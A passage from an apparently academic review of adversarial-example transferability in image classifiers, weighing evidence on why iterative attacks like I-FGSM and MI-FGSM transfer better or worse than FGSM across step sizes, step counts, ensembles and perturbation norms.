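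Later reruns support the ranking more than the exact figures. The variance-tuning paper of 2021 measured 43.6% for MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4, about five points below the original. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, again with ε = 16, T = 10 and α = 1.6 for untargeted ones. With ResNet-50 as the source, their success rates on undefended targets were:

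| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |

The last four are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. FGSM beats I-FGSM on all seven targets, so the 2017 result also holds for designs that did not exist then. Momentum's lead over FGSM is only 3 to 9 points, compared with 20 between Inception v3 and Inception v4.

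The same benchmark reports averages of 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. These are close because they include the source model, ResNet-50, which I-FGSM fools on 99.6% of images and FGSM on 49.2%. Without ResNet-50, the averages over the remaining 12 targets and defences are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM.

### From one step to ten

Dong and colleagues then varied the number of steps, T, from 1 to 10 on Inception v3, with ε still at 16. As they added steps, I-FGSM's success rate on the other three networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. With one step, both attacks are FGSM, and their success rate on Inception v4 was 28.2%. By the tenth step, I-FGSM's rate on that network had fallen to 22.8%, while MI-FGSM's had risen to 48.8%.

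The falling curve does not prove that iterative attacks easily overfit, although Dong and colleagues take it as proof. They set α = ε/T, so the step size fell as the number of steps rose, and the perturbation probably shrank too, as in the experiment of Su and colleagues. If the gradient signs were random at each step, the root-mean-square change after T steps would be about ε/√T, or 5 at T = 10, compared with 16 for FGSM. Real gradient signs are more consistent than that, but the perturbation would still shrink. The lower transfer could therefore come from overfitting to the source model or from a smaller perturbation, and the sweep does not separate the two.

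Dong and colleagues also measured how far successive updates agree, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for updates at right angles. When each update moves every pixel by plus or minus α, the cosine is the share of pixels that keep their direction minus the share that reverse. Averaged over 1,000 images, it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. The algorithm nearly guarantees this result, since successive running sums have all but one of their gradients in common. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it doesn't establish that steadiness causes the better transfer. Dong and colleagues say only that it can explain the difference "in some sense".

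They also point out that steadier updates enlarge the L2 norm of the perturbation, because pixels that keep moving the same way travel further, and that this may help transfer. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) later proposed the norm as an alternative to the overfitting explanation. A larger norm could well explain part of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, but not its lead over FGSM, which already moves practically every pixel by the full ε and so has about the largest L2 norm the budget permits.

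Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, found an even steeper fall. When examples were transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 at ε = 16, I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with 20. MI-FGSM also transferred less well with more steps, which the 2017 sweep had not shown.

Tao and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the optimiser rather than to overfitting. A sign step of size α on pixel i is the same as an ordinary gradient step of size α/|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the pixel's gradient. As the attack nears a maximum of the loss, |gᵢ| shrinks, so the implied step size grows when it should be getting smaller. The image then overshoots the maximum or swings around it. Tao and colleagues propose a variant of MI-FGSM in which the implied step size for a pixel can never increase, and they prove that its average iterate converges to the maximum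 when the loss is concave near the image. They report that this variant improves transfer and makes attacks more stable.

Overshooting may not explain why transfer falls from one step to ten. It should hurt the attack on the source model first, yet ten-step I-FGSM fools its source model, ResNet-50, almost every time in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. This evidence is not decisive, because an attack can fool a model without reaching the maximum of its loss. Under α = ε/T, a longer run also takes smaller steps, which should make overshooting less severe. Finally, the convergence proof concerns the source model's loss, and according to the overfitting account, a higher loss there is what causes poor transfer.

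### Larger budgets, with more steps

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with perturbation sizes ε from 1 to 40 and tested the images on ResNet-152. Transfer rose roughly linearly with ε for all three attacks, and most steeply for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore needs a smaller, less visible change than the other two to reach a given success rate.

Only FGSM's line shows the effect of the budget ε alone, because the iterative attacks kept α at 1 and took more steps as ε grew. If extra steps help MI-FGSM and harm I-FGSM, as the sweep of T suggests, then MI-FGSM's line is steeper than it would be with a constant T, and I-FGSM's is flatter.

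On the source model, both iterative attacks soon reached 100%, while FGSM's success fell once ε was large. The linear approximation explains the fall, as it did for the one-step results on Inception in 2016. Oddly, FGSM's images became worse at fooling the source model but better at fooling another model. Part of the reason may be that large perturbations damage an image whatever their direction. Liu and colleagues added random noise to images that their networks classified correctly. Their ResNet-152 misclassified 9% of them when the noise had a root-mean-square size of 14, and 33% when it had a size of 37. Towards the upper end of the range from 1 to 40, a good share of what counts as transfer could be errors of this kind, which don't depend on the source model.

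### Three source models instead of one

Liu and colleagues had proposed in 2016 that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another. They ran their 100-step optimiser against four networks at once and tested the images on a fifth network, which classified at most 6% of them correctly. When they used only one source network, the networks they tested classified between 5% and 39% of the images correctly, although the perturbation was larger.

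Dong and colleagues used the same idea to compare one step with ten. They held out one of their four ordinary networks as the target and attacked the other three together by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before it turns them into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + w₃l₃(x), with each weight equal to 1/3

The attack then computes the loss from these averaged scores, as if they belonged to a single network. Averaging the three networks' probabilities or losses instead gave less transfer in every case. With those methods, each network's gradient depends on how wrong that network already is, so the attack concentrates on the networks that are easiest to fool.

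With ε = 16 and T = 10, success on the held-out network was as follows:

| Held-out target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

When adversarial examples are made on a group of three networks, ten-step I-FGSM has a higher success rate than one-step FGSM on every target, under all three ways of combining the networks. On Inception v4, switching the source from Inception v3 alone to the group of three raised the success rate of FGSM from 28.2% to 39.9% and that of I-FGSM from 22.8% to 61.0%.

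The overfitting account predicts this. An error that only one network makes is of little use to an attack that must also raise the loss of two others, so extra steps are more likely to find errors that all three share, and these are more likely to extend to a fourth. FGSM underfits the source models. It fooled the combined sources on only 54% to 57% of images, compared with more than 99% for I-FGSM, so adding more source models does not help it. The result is also hard to explain by perturbation size, since I-FGSM's perturbation has the smaller L2 norm.

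The reversal has limits. The paper's first version reports a test with eight source networks, four of them adversarially trained, and with two targets from other families, VGG-16 and a DenseNet. The budget was again 16. The figures are target error rates, and the column for one step is FGSM:

| Steps T | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM on VGG-16 | 61.6% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 52.4% | 47.1% | 44.4% | 42.8% |
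| I-FGSM on DenseNet | 56.2% | 65.3% | 63.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| MI-FGSM on VGG-16 | 61.6% | – | 74.0% | 75.9% | 76.6% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| MI-FGSM on DenseNet | 56.2% | – | 76.1% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 82.9% |

On DenseNet, I-FGSM beats FGSM with 3 or 4 steps and loses to it from 12 onwards, so which method ranks higher in a study can depend on its choice of T. On VGG-16, I-FGSM never beats FGSM. Even with eight source models, I-FGSM's transfer fell with more steps, whereas MI-FGSM's was still rising slightly at 20. As before, the number of steps may not be the only cause of the drop from 4 steps to 20, because α also fell from 4 to 0.8.

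Under an L2 limit, the reversal also appears on only some targets. With six source networks and 20 steps, the plain iterative attack transferred better than the single-step attack on three of seven held-out targets and worse on the other four, which were ResNet-152 and all three adversarially trained networks.

An attack that combined momentum with several source models won the untargeted attack track of a 2017 public contest, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The organisers ran 91 untargeted attacks against other teams' defences at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The winning entry, from Dong's team, used eight source models, ten steps and μ = 1. It fooled the defences 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of momentum alone, because the entry also differed from the baseline in its source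 models and number of steps, and the runner-up's score rounded to 78% too.

Dong and colleagues close by extending their discussion of overfitting into an analogy between making an adversarial example and training a model. The pixels correspond to the weights, the source models to the training data, and transfer to a new network to generalisation, which is a trained model's accuracy on data it has not seen. Momentum and more training data usually improve generalisation, so momentum and more source models should improve transfer. In this analogy, attacking a single source model is like training on a single data point, and taking many steps would probably lead to overfitting.

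The analogy is weakest where it treats networks as data. Standard generalisation theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out that source models are not independent, since networks trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. Three related networks therefore constrain an attack less than three unrelated ones would. This may be why I-FGSM led FGSM by 26 points when Inception v3 was held out, but by only 8 when ResNet-152 was held out, which left three Inception designs as the source models.

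## Why later steps might transfer less: pixel interactions and distance from the clean image

Two explanations from after 2017 are more specific than the analogy with overfitting in training, which does not identify what later steps add that only the source model responds to. One is that extra steps build up combinations of pixel changes that work only together. The other is that a gradient becomes less useful against other networks as the image moves away from the original.

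### Interactions between pixel changes

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) treat the pixel changes in a perturbation as players in a cooperative game. Some changes matter only in combination. For example, a row of altered pixels may form an edge that affects the source model, and the effect may vanish if a few of those pixels are left unchanged. The researchers suggest that when a perturbation relies heavily on such combinations, it is a sign of overfitting to the source model.

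To measure it, let v(S) be the rise in the source model's loss when the attacker applies only the changes in a set S and leaves every other pixel clean. For two changes a and b outside S, the extra effect of making both is:

Δ = v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

The interaction I_ab is the average of Δ over all sets S of the other changes, with each set size weighted equally. It is positive if the two changes have more effect together than separately, and negative if they have less.

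For small perturbations the interaction has a much simpler form. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The entry H_ab is the rate at which the gradient at pixel a changes as pixel b changes. To second order:

rise in loss ≈ Σ g_a δ_a + ½ Σ δ_a H_ab δ_b

When this goes into the formula for Δ, everything cancels except the terms that contain both a and b:

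I_ab = δ_a H_ab δ_b

The total interaction over all pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself, is δᵀHδ. Doubling every pixel change quadruples this total, so comparing the interactions of two attacks means little unless their perturbations are the same size.

### Why more steps should raise the interaction

An invented two-pixel image illustrates the argument. Suppose changes δ₁ and δ₂ to the pixels raise the loss by 3δ₁ + δ₂ + ½(δ₁ + δ₂)². The gradient at the clean image is then (3, 1), and every entry of H is 1. A single gradient step with step size 1 gives the perturbation (3, 1). Together, the two changes raise the loss by 18. Separately, the first raises it by 13.5 and the second by 1.5. The interaction is the difference, 18 − 15 = 3, which matches δ₁H₁₂δ₂.

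If the attack instead takes two steps of half the length, the first reaches (1.5, 0.5), where the gradient has grown to (5, 3), and the second ends at (4, 2). The interaction is now 8. The third row of the table uses a simplified form of momentum, in which each step follows the average of the gradients so far.

| Attack | Perturbation | L2 norm | Interaction | Interaction after rescaling to the one-step L2 norm |
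|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two steps | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Two steps with averaged gradients | (3.5, 1.5) | 3.8 | 5.25 | 3.6 |

Most of the rise from 3 to 8 comes from the larger perturbation. Only the rise from 3 to 4 comes from a change of direction. The first step changed the gradient, so the second step shifted the perturbation towards the combination in which the pixels reinforce each other.

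Several of the same researchers extended this to any number of pixels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, split the perturbation along the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular directions that each have a single curvature λ. Let γ be the gradient's component in one of these directions and β the total step length. The two attacks then move the image this far along it:

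One step: βγ

Infinitely many tiny steps: γ(exp(βλ) − 1)/λ

The multi-step attack moves farther than the one-step attack along a direction if λ is positive, and the ratio between the two distances grows with λ. Each direction adds λ times the squared distance to the total interaction, so if no λ is negative, the multi-step total is at least as large as the one-step total. For perturbations with equal L2 norms, the theorem still holds because the multi-step attack puts a larger share of its squared length into high-curvature directions.

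The proof assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. It also requires every λ to be nonnegative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive this for the cross-entropy loss by assuming that the perturbation does not change which of the network's units are active. The 2020 version of the theorem allows a finite number of steps but assumes that the entries of H are very small.

Both versions leave out clipping and the sign function, and the sign function matters a good deal. In the two-pixel example, both gradients stay positive, so FGSM and I-FGSM with α = ε/T both end at (ε, ε) and have the same interaction. On real images, I-FGSM with this step size usually changes pixels by less than FGSM does, which lowers its interaction. If two perturbations had the same pattern but root-mean-square sizes of 5 and 16, the smaller would have about a tenth of the interaction of the larger. The theorem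 therefore does not show that I-FGSM has more interaction than FGSM when the two share only a budget.

Wang, Ren and colleagues checked the prediction for perturbations of equal size. They divided ImageNet images into 16 by 16 squares and measured interactions between squares, because measuring them between pixels takes too much computation. On a ResNet and a DenseNet, multi-step perturbations tended to have larger interactions than one-step perturbations of the same magnitude, and larger than Gaussian noise.

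### Does interaction predict transfer?

Wang, Ren and colleagues examined how interaction between pixels relates to transfer. They made perturbations on two ResNets and tested them on two DenseNets, then did the reverse. They varied the settings of an optimisation-based attack but stopped every run at the same L2 norm. For each setting, they averaged the interaction on the source model and the rise in the target model's highest wrong logit relative to the correct label's logit. The two averages were negatively correlated, so settings with more interaction tended to transfer less well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later reported a strong negative correlation with the same design on 50 images.

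The L2 norm was fixed, so a difference in overall size cannot explain the correlation. But the researchers varied the form and weight of a penalty on perturbation size, not the number of steps, and they took the lower transfer of multi-step attacks from other researchers' earlier work. One of their experiments links steps to interaction and another links interaction to transfer, but together they do not show that extra steps reduce transfer by raising interaction.

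The 2022 theorem concerns the loss, but in 2020 Wang, Ren and colleagues measured interactions in the gap between the highest logit of any wrong label and the logit of the correct label. If the active units stayed the same, as the proof assumes, every logit would be a linear function of the pixels, and the gap would show interactions only where a different wrong label came to have the highest logit. Much of the interaction they measured may therefore come from changes in active units, which the theorem leaves out.

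Zhang, Wang and colleagues also propose a reason for the correlation. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the source model's second choice is "dog". An attack will mostly push the image towards "dog", which helps little against a target model whose second choice is "horse". If the source model has no clear second choice, the attack mainly weakens "cat", which should work on both models. They prove that, for a one-step attack and under further assumptions, interaction is lower when the wrong labels are more evenly balanced. They only assume, from experience with such networks, that this balance also improves transfer.

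### Reducing interaction directly

A more direct test is to lower the interaction and see whether transfer improves. Wang, Ren and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the average interaction from the loss that the attack maximises. They ran 100 steps of size 2 at a budget of 16, with PGD as the baseline. With ResNet-34 as the source, the success rates were:

| Target | PGD | With interaction penalty |
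|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| Inception v3 | 29.4% | 56.4% |
| Inception v4 | 24.2% | 54.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.9% | 49.1% |

The penalty raised transfer for all 39 pairs of a single source model and a different target model, by 7 to 30 points and 20 on average. The results were less uniform with three source models at once. Success on DenseNet-201, which was not one of the sources, fell from 96.8% to 94.0%.

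The researchers noticed that MI-FGSM transferred best at an intermediate step, so they scored each baseline at its best step out of the 100. They chose that step for each image from the results on the other images. Because the baselines were already scored at their best step, the penalty did more than prevent the damage from running PGD too long, but its gain is only weak evidence about why later steps transfer worse.

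The penalised attack may also work for a reason other than low interaction. The researchers estimate the penalty by repeatedly choosing 32 of the 256 squares at random. The penalised objective therefore also rewards a perturbation for still working without those 32 squares and for working on those squares alone. As a result, the attack uses gradients from many partly altered images, some of them nearly clean. Averaging over varied inputs is a common way to improve transfer, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of lower interaction. The researchers also made perturbations only by reducing interaction, with no classification loss, and these transferred moderately well. Reducing interaction may therefore be a form of attack as well as a way to curb overfitting.

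The published success rates also come without L2 norms, so the penalised perturbations could have had larger L2 norms while staying within the L∞ limit. Success rose by similar amounts under an L2 limit, which makes larger perturbations less likely to be the whole explanation. For example, success from ResNet-34 to Inception v3 rose from 61.5% to 83.7% under the L2 limit.

### Momentum does not fit the ordering

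Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that several existing methods improve transfer because they reduce interaction, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues extend the claim to twelve methods. One method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reduced the measured interaction on ResNet-34 from 0.42 to 0.10 and transferred better than PGD. The 2020 paper gives a proof for momentum but no measured interactions. The proof covers the simplified version in the two-pixel table, which omits the sign function and the division by the L1 norm.

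In that proof, plain multi-step gradient ascent raises interaction above the one-step level, and momentum halves the increase. Transfer does not depend on interaction alone, however. If it did, FGSM would transfer best, MI-FGSM next and I-FGSM worst, but in Dong and colleagues' tests MI-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. An attack also has to raise the loss, which FGSM often fails to do even on its source model.

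The negative correlation between pixel interaction and transfer also fails when the perturbation budget changes. A larger budget usually raises both, so the correlation can hold only among perturbations of similar size.

Later papers have mostly used the interaction account instead of testing it. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists it as one of several explanations of transfer, alongside similar gradients in the source and target models. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) attacks models that relate images to text. It derives a lower interaction for its own attack than for a rival and concludes that its attack will transfer better. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) contains a similar proposition comparing its method with a general multi-step attack. Neither derivation is independent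 evidence for the account, since both assume the negative correlation between interaction and transfer. The inference is also risky, because by the same reasoning FGSM would transfer better than MI-FGSM.

### Gradients close to the clean image

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) begin *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* by varying the number of I-FGSM steps, T, from 1 to 5. They made the examples on ResNet-18 with ε = 16 and α = ε/T, and tested them on three other convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Two steps were enough to fool ResNet-18 every time. On the other networks, FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM with four or more steps.

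They conclude that the directions an attack finds near the clean image transfer better than those found further away. They reason that networks trained on the same photographs learn to rely on similar features in natural images. An adversarial image is unlike the training data, and the more it changes, the more the networks may differ in which features they use. A gradient from the source model would then be less useful for attacking the target model.

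The sweep does not isolate this effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that only the direction of the updates differs between iterations, which is true within one run. But between runs, the step size and probably the final perturbation size changed too, as in Dong and colleagues' sweep.

Longer runs may not use gradients from further away from the clean image. With ε = 16 and no reversals, gradients are computed, on average, at images whose pixels have moved by 6 when T = 4 and by 7.6 when T = 20. If the signs were random at each step, the typical distance would instead fall from about 4 to about 2. Distance from the clean image is therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop between 4 and 20 steps in Dong and colleagues' test with eight source models.

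### Larger steps at the start

If early directions transfer best, an attack should improve when it takes its largest steps first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried four decreasing schedules, each scaled so that the steps added up to the budget. The step sizes below are calculated for ten steps, as in their main experiments. The root-mean-square (RMS) values are also calculated, assuming random signs at each step, so they only roughly indicate how the schedule itself affects the size of the perturbation.

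| Schedule | First step | Last step | RMS change with random signs | Reported average gain in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.1 | – |
| Logarithmic | 2.4 | 0 | 5.6 | 2.66% |
| Linear | 2.9 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.75% |
| Squared | 4.2 | 0.04 | 6.6 | 2.98% |
| Exponential | 10.1 | 0.001 | 10.9 | 2.72% |

All four schedules improved on constant steps, but none did as well as FGSM or I-FGSM with only a few steps. The small gains are consistent with early directions transferring better, but also with an effect of size, because larger early steps leave less room for later reversals.

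The logarithmic schedule uses 15% of the budget on the clean image's gradient and the exponential one uses 63%, so it is harder to explain why their gains differ by less than a tenth of a point. Under the exponential schedule, the later steps add up to only 5.9, so they cannot undo a first step of 10.1. Apart from pixels clipped at 0 or 255, every pixel therefore ends up on the same side of its original value as under FGSM. The exponential and FGSM perturbations differ only in how far the pixels move, yet FGSM transfers better, so its advantage here must come from the size of the changes, either overall or relative to one another.

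Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame the last steps, which they consider too small to be useful. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that late directions transfer poorly, since losing those directions should then matter little.

### Small steps first, and a second copy of the image

Zhang, Liu and colleagues then reversed the schedule and added a second copy of the image. The first copy changes in small steps at the start and larger ones later, so the method computes several gradients while that copy is still close to the clean image. The second copy, which becomes the adversarial example, changes in steps of the same sizes, but each step follows the sign of the average of all the gradients computed so far.

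Across their tests with a single source model, the success rate averaged 92.5%, which they report as 19.4% higher than for plain I-FGSM. With five source models at once, it averaged 97.5%, or 16.2% higher.

These gains are large, but they don't show that closeness to the clean image improves transfer, because the method also averages gradients, much as momentum does. In a separate test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared increasing schedules of different steepness. If closeness improves transfer, the exponential schedule should collect the most transferable gradients, because it keeps the first copy within 5.9 of the clean image until the final step. That schedule performed worst of the four, and the logarithmic schedule, which grows most gently, performed best.

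When Dong and colleagues raised the momentum factor μ above 1, which gave the most weight to the earliest gradients, transfer fell. This is also evidence against a simple rule that earlier gradients are better.

A cleaner experiment would run I-FGSM on the source model and save the gradient at each step. For each saved gradient, the researchers would then start again from the clean image and take one step of size ε along the gradient's sign. Almost every pixel would move by ε in every version, so any difference in transfer would come from where on the path the attack computed the gradient.

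## A fixed step size on ResNet-50, 2022: more steps raise transfer

Dong and colleagues made every step smaller as they increased the number of steps from one to ten, and most of the other sweeps that showed transfer falling did the same. Zhang, Benz and colleagues varied the number and size of the steps separately in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022). When they held the step size constant, more steps raised transfer until it levelled off.

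### Varying step size and step count separately

The researchers attacked ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, using the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest and a budget of 16, and tested the results on several other networks. Transfer rose with the number of steps T when the step size α was fixed. It also rose with α at a given T, especially when T was small. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. The pattern was similar when they added momentum, smoothed the gradient, or randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient.

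They conclude that I-FGSM's apparent overfitting is due to "α rather than T". A 2021 workshop paper from the same group, *On Strength and Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already reported that more iterations strengthen the attack on both the source and target models.

Part of the rise is expected because, with α = 1, a single step uses only a sixteenth of the budget, so a short run produces a very small perturbation. The level part of the curve is better evidence against overfitting, because overfitting should make transfer fall once the attack already fools the source model.

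The main results use 20 steps of size 4. The table shows them alongside results for the same source and budget from the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues.

| Target | FGSM (2026) | I-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6 (2026) | I-FGSM, 20 steps of 4 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 77.3% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 34.8% |

The two studies used different images and probably different trained weights, and the 2022 rates include any images that the target already misclassified before the attack. Small gaps are therefore not meaningful. On Inception v3, for example, 34.8% is not clearly better than FGSM's 32.8%. But the two I-FGSM columns differ by 17 to 44 points, which is hard to explain by the choice of images.

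### Ten steps for one pixel

Consider a pixel with ε = 16 whose loss gradient has the signs +++−++−+−+ over ten steps. FGSM uses only the first sign and moves the pixel by 16. I-FGSM moves it as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | + |
| Change so far, α = 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
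| Change so far, α = 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 16 |

With α = ε/T = 1.6, the pixel ends at 6.4, or 40% of the budget. With α = 4, it ends at 16. Clipping does not affect this run, but it would hold the pixel at 16 if any of the three minus signs were a plus.

Under α = ε/T, if m of the T steps go against the pixel's main direction, its final change is

ε · (1 − 2m/T)

With a step size of ε/T, each backward step reduces a pixel's total change by 2ε/T, because it replaces one forward step and cancels another. Ten steps of 4 add up to 40, so the pixel can take some backward steps and still reach 16.

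The example keeps the signs the same for both step sizes. In a real attack, larger steps would produce different images and therefore different gradients.

The same arithmetic can be applied to a whole image. Suppose that each pixel's gradient points in the pixel's main direction at a random 70% of steps, whatever the step size. The root-mean-square change then works out as follows:

| Steps T | α = ε/T | α = 4, clipped at 16 |
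|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the perturbation's L2 norm after ten steps is about 4,090 under the first rule and 6,600 under the second, compared with 8,290 for FGSM.

This model has no overfitting, because the gradient is equally reliable at every step. But the perturbation still shrinks by more than half in one column and more than triples in the other. If transfer depended only on perturbation size, extra steps would reduce transfer under the first rule and increase it under the second.

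### How much of the budget real attacks use

Measurements on real attacks are close to these figures. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) report that when ε = 16, PGD typically changes pixels by a root-mean-square of about 7. Versions with momentum reach about 12, and FGSM comes close to the maximum of 16. They give this as the reason FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks in Su and colleagues' comparison of 18 classifiers.

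In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023) measured the mean change per pixel for MI-FGSM and four later attacks, with ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6. All five means were between 10 and 11. A mean can't exceed the corresponding root-mean-square, so this fits with Chen and colleagues' figure of 12 for attacks with momentum. The five did not include plain I-FGSM, which would probably have used even less of the budget.

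Pixels could fall short because they stop moving early or because they keep reversing. Zhu and colleagues checked both possibilities for MI-FGSM and one of the later attacks. More than 95% of pixels kept changing throughout the run, and more than half of the signs were still reversing at the end, so reversals are the main cause. They must have been less common earlier in the run, because a mean change of 10 to 11 requires about eight of the ten steps to go the same way. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to gradients that are large at a few pixels and small at most others. This could explain it only for an attack that steps along the gradient itself, because a sign step moves a pixel by α however small its gradient is.

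Other researchers had already questioned the ε/T rule. In *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues noticed that single-step attacks often transferred better than iterative ones, and found that multiplying the step size ε/T by a constant to make it larger improved untargeted transfer. They suggested that larger steps avoid poor local maxima of the loss, and that larger final pixel changes might also contribute. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) called the ε/T setting "unreasonable" because larger steps also helped targeted attacks. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) proposed using a large step size and running for longer, even though the perturbation would then be clipped.

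### Does the L2 norm explain transfer?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues report a high positive correlation between the L2 norm of I-FGSM's perturbations and their transfer rate. This is weak evidence that larger perturbations cause more transfer, because the norm, the number of steps and the source model's loss can all rise together during a run. Researchers later examined the norm in tests on commercial image-recognition services as well.

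Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the perturbation size. They ran seven gradient-based optimisers on four source models at ε = 16 and tested the images on nine other networks. In the first experiment, every attack stopped when the source model's loss reached the same value. With one small exception, the optimisers that produced larger perturbations transferred better. They then added a reward for distance from the clean image and again stopped the attacks at the same loss. This made the perturbations larger, and transfer rose in every case. When they finally stopped the attacks at a root-mean-square change of 15, nearly all the optimisers transferred about equally well.

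The second experiment is the strongest evidence that size matters, because it rules out a higher source loss as the explanation. It does not isolate size completely, since the extra reward also changes the direction of the perturbation. In the third experiment, the attacks could differ only a little in how far they moved each pixel, because a root-mean-square change of 15 puts most pixels near the limit of 16. They could still differ in which way they moved each pixel, but any such difference had little effect on transfer.

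In the first experiment, plain gradient descent produced perturbations that were larger and transferred better than those from the two momentum methods. Momentum methods usually transfer better, so this result supports the view that part of their usual advantage comes from producing larger perturbations.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues point out that the norm can't be the whole explanation. FGSM's norm is already about as large as the budget allows, so I-FGSM could never beat it if only the norm mattered. I-FGSM does beat it, with a perturbation that is no larger. Some of the later steps must therefore improve the choice of which pixels to brighten and which to darken, whereas overfitting would make that choice worse.

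Combining attack methods gives further evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing together, the transfer success rate from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 rose from 34.8% to 82.4%, with the same budget, step size and step count. A larger norm cannot explain most of this increase, since FGSM fooled Inception v3 on only about a third of images in the 2026 benchmark.

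Zhu and colleagues' remedy for reversals is also hard to explain by perturbation size alone. Their attack multiplies a pixel's step size by 0.94 each time the pixel reverses. In the ten-step example above, this would leave the pixel at about 6.0 instead of 6.4, using slightly less of the budget. They chose 0.94 after testing factors from 0.5 to 1, where 1 means no shrinking. They argue that smaller steps let the pixel settle near the best value instead of swinging around it.

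### How far the true label falls

A success rate counts every misclassification equally, however far the correct label falls in the classifier's ranking. Benz and Zhang's slides about this work, *Adversarial Transferability and Beyond*, give the example of a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog. A weak attack pushes the correct label from first to second place, and a stronger one pushes it to fifth.

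The 2022 paper therefore also records the correct label's position, which it calls the interest class rank, and averages it over the images. On ImageNet the rank runs from 1, where the classifier is right, to 1,000, where the correct label is ranked least likely. A single image's rank determines its result under any top-k scoring. For example, an image with rank 20 counts as fooled under top-1, top-5 and top-10 scoring, but not under top-30. The average rank doesn't show how many images are fooled at a given k, because a few images with very high ranks can raise it a good deal.

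On the target networks, the average rank rose with both the step size and the step count, much as the success rate did. After 20 steps, it reached only about 15 with α = 1, compared with about 40 with α = 4. The 20-step setting with α = 1 has the same budget, step size and step count as Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 experiment on Inception networks, in which iterative examples did especially badly under top-5 scoring. The small step size may have contributed to that result, although the networks were different.

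Zhang, Benz and colleagues also compared three losses, each with 20 steps of size 4. The first, known as the C&W loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct label's logit. The second is cross-entropy. The third, which they call relative cross-entropy, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K labels:

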